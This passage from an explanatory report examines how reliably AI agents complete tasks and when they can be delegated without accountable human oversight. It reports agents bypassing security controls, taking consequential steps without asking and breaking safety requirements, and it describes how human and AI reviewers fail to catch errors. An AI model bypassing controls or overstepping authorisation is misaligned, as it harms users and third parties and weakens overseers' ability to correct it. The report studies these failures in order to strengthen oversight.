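METR also warns against reading a horizon as the time an ordinary employee would need for a task. The people it timed were new to the project, like a freelancer, so someone familiar with the work would finish sooner. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually score them. Agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design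 new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures for its own researchers' work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, the company estimated how often coding agents completed a research task without human help:

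| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work probably explains much of the gap between a 46% success rate on tasks of a few hours and a time horizon of a working week. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a task inside a company often depends on earlier conversations and unfamiliar code. OpenAI also counts only tasks that needed no help, so a task may not count if the agent asked one sensible question.

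The type of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Doubling the length lowered the October success rate by 11 points. If agents were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, doubling the length would have cut the rate from 46% to about 21% (0.46²). The failures therefore seem to be concentrated in particular tasks, as in ShellBench.

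These success rates cover many different tasks, so they don't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same one. The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October. If researchers gave the agents harder work after seeing them improve, the figures understate the progress.

### Tracing failures to a cause

An agent that succeeds in one run of a task and fails in another, starting from the same request and files, is evidently able to do the task. It could still have failed because it sometimes loses track of the goal, misunderstands what causes what, or misses a connection between facts that are far apart.

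Most classifications of agent failures record what went wrong rather than why. Of the 48,288 failed attempts in ShellBench, 70% broke only correctness requirements, 9% broke only safety requirements and 20% broke both. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, but an agent could get a refund wrong because it forgot the company's policy, overlooked a booking or made an arithmetic mistake.

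One ShellBench task shows how hard it is to tell why an agent failed. The user wants a restaurant for dinner and a short note that names "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email reveals a private party there that evening. Another restaurant has a table free only at a more distant branch. The agent chose the right place in 828 of 846 attempts, so it had apparently connected the records. Yet only 220 attempts passed, and 518 failed solely because the note left out a required source. Koc and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the agent forgot that part of the request, never opened the file, or decided that the file wasn't decisive.

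The safety requirements that agents broke most often provide a better clue. Koc and colleagues list the top ten from 17 of the tasks. Six depend on connecting separate records, such as a work call and a child's school pickup, or a current journey and an old train booking. Three concern private information that the agent should have withheld, and one combines both. In the pickup case, 76% of attempts failed. The list suggests that agents often miss connections in this kind of work. But the designers chose where to put the traps, so the list is weak evidence of how often each cause arises elsewhere. An agent may also have noticed the pickup even if its plan left it out.

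A failure can also have more than one cause, as many of the failed CL-bench answers did. Different causes, such as self-conditioning and a misunderstood task, can also produce the same symptoms.

Changing one condition and running the task again gives stronger evidence. Three experiments described earlier did this, each testing a different cause. Results improved when Wu told coding agents which source took precedence, when Ferrara supplied the physical calculation, and when Zhang and colleagues repeated the question at the end of the text. Each cause therefore affects results in at least one setting, but the experiments used different tasks and models, so we can't tell from them how much of an agent's general inconsistency each cause explains.

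A direct comparison would repeat tasks on which an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, with the goal restated, the relevant causal facts supplied, or the relevant records placed next to the request. The roughly 9,400 sets of three attempts with mixed results in ShellBench would be a good place to start. Any failures that persisted under all three changes would need another explanation, such as an arithmetic error or a faulty tool.

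## Which tasks can be delegated without accountable human oversight

When an agent usually succeeds but sometimes fails, its user must decide who will catch the failures and who will answer for the ones nobody catches. Accountable human oversight means supervision by an identified person who can understand, stop and correct the system and who answers for the result, though few tasks need all of that at every step.

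### Approving, checking and answering

People use "human oversight" for three different arrangements. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. A clerk could approve each payment before it goes out, an accountant could compare the month's payments with the invoices afterwards, and the company is accountable for correcting any payment to the wrong supplier. The company could do without the clerk and the accountant, but it would still owe the right supplier the money. And a clerk who clicks "approve" 200 times a day may not be accountable for any of those payments.

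In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket, although the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. The airline refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The conversation took place in 2022, so the chatbot was probably not a modern language model, but the tribunal applied the ordinary law on careless statements, and its reasoning didn't depend on the technology.

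A complete record of an agent's actions doesn't establish who is accountable for them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a log is only evidence. Accountability also requires someone who can question the action and demand a correction.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each step. The main exception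 is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, education and emergency patient triage, but not most coding and bookkeeping agents.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Ordinary liability law applies in the meantime, so a company that deploys an agent now can be held liable for harm the agent causes.

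### Properties of the task

How much supervision a task needs depends partly on the task's properties. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven, three of which bear most directly on oversight: verifiability (how easily someone can check the result), reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects) and criticality (how much harm a failure would do).

Tomašev and colleagues call delegation "trustless" when a task is so verifiable that the user can rely on the check instead of the agent, as with mathematical proofs and formally verified code. At the other extreme, open-ended research requires either an agent the user has good reason to trust or expensive human supervision. They also want tighter limits on irreversible actions, so an agent that sends an email needs more supervision than one that only drafts it.

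The properties interact. A mistake is reversible only if someone notices it while a good copy still exists, so poor verifiability can make a reversible task irreversible in practice. Low stakes can make up for poor verifiability. For example, when an agent picks a logo for an internal newsletter, little depends on the choice, even though no program can determine whether the logo is good.

Users can also change the properties by changing what the agent may do. In their review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) note that a narrow coding agent with tests and a version history may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that clicks through an online account. They propose widening an agent's powers only where there is evidence that its authority is limited, failures will be detected, and the system can recover safely. In the literature they reviewed, agents'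 reach had grown faster than this evidence.

### What a human review is worth

A simple calculation shows how the stakes affect the value of a review. Suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of its tasks, an automatic check catches 90% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs $5,000:

expected loss per task = error rate × share the check misses × loss = 0.02 × 0.10 × $5,000 = $10

A human reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining errors saves $8 per task. At $60 an hour, the review is worth its cost only if it takes less than eight minutes. If a missed error costs $1 million, the expected loss is $2,000 per task and the same reviewer saves $1,600, which pays for more than 26 hours of work. Dropping the review would then be a costly mistake, even though the agent is just as reliable.

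The calculation is weaker than it looks because it assumes the reviewer catches 80% of the errors that the automatic check missed. These errors are probably harder to spot than average, and the reviewer may overlook them for the same reason the check did. If the reviewer catches only 30% of them, the saving falls from $8 to $3. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI review systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Another reviewer with the same weakness would not have caught these seven either.

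The error rates are also usually unknown. If a check misses no errors in 1,500 tasks, the user can be about 95% confident that the true rate of missed errors is below 0.2%, the figure assumed in the example. But someone has to examine all 1,500 results with a better method than the check being tested, and a new model or a different kind of task can make the estimate out of date. Averages can also mislead, because one loss of $1 million counts the same in this calculation as 200 losses of $5,000, while a small firm might survive only the smaller losses.

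The calculation also leaves out harm to third parties, unless the company pays for it. Suppose the $5,000 loss falls on customers, and only one in ten gets the money back. The company's expected loss drops to $1 per task and the review saves it 80 cents, so it has little reason to pay for a reviewer, although the total harm is the same. Liability rules like the one in *Moffatt* move the loss back to the company, but only when the injured person finds out what happened and complains. Shi and DiFranzo looked for safeguards in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 gave clear information on how agents use tools, six on where a person can step in before an action, two on how to repair a mistake, and one on how to challenge an action. Companies may have safeguards they don't describe publicly, so these counts don't show how many agents lack them.

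### How well people review

Some critics argue that human review does little good and slows down systems that are better than the reviewer. Both complaints have some merit, since nobody could have read the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof as the agents wrote them, and a person who has to approve hundreds of routine steps will soon stop reading them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that current oversight works badly, but they blame the way companies build and use agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", starting from the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. An agent's user also has to follow long records of rapid actions while doing their own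 work. As approvals become routine, users rely on quick habits instead of careful judgement.

They add that the damage could feed back into the models' training. If developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of success, training may reward confident, easily skimmed reports over ones that invite scrutiny.

They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They think better explanations would help, but reading them takes the same attention that is already scarce. They also reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, since that depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

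This position paper draws on extensive research on automation, but much of its newer evidence consists of self-reports or concerns chatbots rather than agents. The feedback loop through training is a hypothesis. The paper makes a good case that frequent approval prompts are a weak safeguard, but its evidence doesn't show how fast overseers of agents lose their skills. If the decline is substantial, the 80% in the cost example would fall over time without anybody noticing.

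Several of the proposed remedies could reveal such a decline or slow it. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the agent's, do some of the work unaided, and take turns. Managers can assign reviews only to people who don't gain from an approval. They can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, to estimate their own company's catch rate. That estimate may be too high, because planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every AI review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on its planted contradictions.

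Measurements suggest that human reviewers make frequent mistakes. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), two people independently judged the same 157 runs by office agents and reached the same verdict on 73.9% of them. When two reviewers disagree on whether a run passed, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate was at least 13%. An AI judge agreed with a human reviewer more often, on 81.8% of runs. This doesn't show that the AI judge is more accurate, because it could share the mistakes that people typically make.

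The information reviewers see may matter as much as who they are. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites audits of research produced by AI systems, evenly split between sound and flawed work. The audits were 53.7% accurate when based on the finished paper alone, hardly better than guessing, but 81.5% accurate with records of how the system had done the work. An accountant who sees only an agent's summary is in a similar position to the auditors who saw only the paper.

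Users may also be worst at noticing the failures that matter most. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted 6,623 reported failures into 23 types. They then surveyed 73 experienced users, only 36 of whom described a specific failure of their own when asked to recall one. Each participant then read scenarios for five types of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Types rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types. Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included agents bypassing security controls and taking consequential steps without asking.

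These are ratings rather than measured detection rates, with only 14 to 17 people per type, and participants may have assumed that a hidden failure must be worse. The study could also understate the problem, because people can only report failures they noticed. The numbers for bypassed security (5 of 17) and leaked information (1 of 14) may be low partly because nobody saw some incidents. A company that relies on complaints would then hear least about its worst failures. Technical limits on what an agent can reach work whether or not anyone notices a failure, which is a good reason to use them for agents that sometimes exceed their authorisation.

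### Whether AI reviewers can take over

An AI reviewer could be a poor judge, even though it doesn't get tired and can read everything. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models whether finished code changes were correct. Half of the changes were wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time. Four Claude models and three Chinese models accepted 77–95% of the wrong changes, while three OpenAI models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

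The wrong changes in this test came from agents that had already declared them finished, so most of the obvious mistakes were gone. That makes the test harder than ordinary code review, but it is a fair test of a second check, which has to find what the first one missed. A strict reviewer with this level of skill creates a lot of extra work. If two errors remain among 1,000 results, and the reviewer rejects 60% of wrong results and 50% of correct ones, it will reject about 500 results, of which roughly one is wrong.

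*RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of hardware designs rarely miss bugs but often reject correct designs. Asking the reviewers for their reasoning before their verdict brought the largest improvement. The paper also recommends combining different models. This helped in Litvak's test too, although Litvak did not count false alarms. But different models often have trouble with the same work. In a test by Cuadron and Gupta, all ten models failed the same 16% of 280 coding projects on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of projects failed by all ten would have been less than one.

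Many systems now have one agent that turns other agents' reports into a decision. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight models in this role with a benchmark called RI-Bench. As judges, the models received a correct case record and a lawyer's argument that contained a false statement about the procedure, and they repeated the false statement in only 2.9% of rulings. They did worse when they had to judge quality. As conference chairs, they received the full paper, three vague reviews on one side and a detailed one on the other. The share of cases in which they sided with the vague majority, against the conference's real decision, ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. When they reported witness evidence to a parliamentary committee, 20–65% of their citations omitted both limitations that the witness had attached to the claim.

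A model that sides with the majority may be right, since the conference's real decision may have been wrong, so Xie and colleagues also had the models decide from the paper alone. Adding the vague reviews raised the rate at which models reached the majority's verdict by 17 percentage points on average, with no increase for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Telling the models to judge independently removed this effect on average.

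Having a second agent review the first agent's recommendation added very little. The second agent had the same documents and made the final decision, and the two agreed in 933 of 944 cases.

Dividing work among a team of agents can also make the result less safe. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients whom the program selected for treatment. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was only about one point. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five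 models.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent looks after its own part and leaves the whole to others. In the sepsis task, whether any agent had tested the complete program, found harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. This statistical comparison doesn't prove the cause, but the safety lead's success also supports this explanation. A program that treated every patient would get full marks, so the score rewards caution more than accuracy.

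AI checks look more useful alongside fixed rules. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), agents made fewer high-severity errors when software rules and an AI checker screened their work than when limited permissions were the only safeguard. The difference was 5.0 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on which agent the researchers left out of the analysis. With the rules alone, the difference was 2.3 to 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

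AI reviewers can therefore take over some of the checking. For example, an agent acting as safety lead can find and repair a fault. But it can't be held accountable for the outcome, because it can't compensate a patient or lose a licence.

### Four tasks

The four tasks in the table run from the easiest to delegate to the hardest:

| Task | Can a program check it? | Can someone undo a mistake? | Ability it depends on most | What is left for a person |
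|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, once the theorem is stated | Yes | Keeping to the goal | Confirm that the theorem is the intended one |
| Code change with tests | In part | Usually, until release | Connecting distant information | Try the result before building on it |
| Ledger edit | Amounts yes, categories no | Yes, if an earlier copy exists | Connecting distant information | Sample the judgements and sign the accounts |
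| Medical triage | Only in part, and too late | Often not | Understanding causes | Set the trade-off, audit, override and answer |

Writing proofs in a language such as Lean is the clearest case for delegation without supervision. Since the checker rejects faulty steps, the main remaining risk is that the agents prove a different theorem from the one the user meant. Somebody who understands the subject has to read the theorem's statement, which may take only a few minutes even if the proof has millions of lines. If a company relies on the proof, for example as evidence that a medical device's software can't crash, the company has to answer for whether the theorem describes the real device.

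Checks on code changes are weaker, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left, and hidden tests checked the result. The models completed about 95% of requests that started from sound code but only 51% of the chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 66.7%. Most of this drop comes from failures compounding over the chain. At 95% per request, 36% of chains would finish without a failure, and the measured figure was 39%.

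More worryingly, after a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, partly because the requests that followed mistakes were harder. But the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the human developers' code. The agents' own tests did little to prevent this. For nine of the ten models, the most common fault was breaking something the request hadn't mentioned, which is a failure to connect a change with distant parts of the code.

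When the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try once more, it completed 59% of chains instead of 51%, and a repaired mistake no longer harmed later requests. But the repairs also broke some working features. A user can delegate a single change without watching the agent work if the change has good tests and is easy to roll back. When the agent makes twenty changes in a row, someone should try out each one before the agent builds on it.

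A program can check only part of a ledger edit. It can confirm that every payment is still there with the same date and amount, which would catch the kind of loss that agents caused in repeated document edits, but it can't tell whether a dinner was a business expense, because that depends on facts outside the ledger. A treasurer could keep the old version, let an agent categorize the entries without approving each one, then run the comparison and closely review a random sample and the largest items. The agent shouldn't have access to the bank account, because a payment is much harder to reverse than a wrong category. The treasurer still signs the accounts and is accountable for them, since a mistake can leave an employee without a refund or give the tax office a false figure.

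Triage scores badly on all three properties. A patient sent home by mistake may die before anyone discovers the error. If a treated patient recovers, nobody can observe whether they would have recovered anyway, so even complete records don't reveal every wrong decision. The system has to judge how treatment would change the outcome, and confounders in hospital data can mislead it, as in the kidney-stone example. The patient bears the harm and usually had no say in whether to use an agent.

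The sepsis task also shows why someone must be accountable for the choice of goal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To reach 95%, a program must treat at least 27 people, which costs $1,445 per patient even if it never treats anyone unnecessarily. Within the budget it can treat only 14, so at least half of the sepsis patients go untreated, and according to the task description, a missed case is fatal. Since no agent can meet both goals, someone must decide which to relax. That is a choice about money and lives, and a hospital is still responsible for it if it lets an agent decide.

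A hospital can keep accountable oversight of triage without having a doctor approve every decision. If a system missed fewer cases than doctors do, requiring their approval could delay treatment and lead to deaths, especially if they approved nearly everything anyway. The hospital would still have to set the trade-off, follow up the patients it sent home, give its doctors the power to override or stop the system, and answer to the families of the patients it failed.
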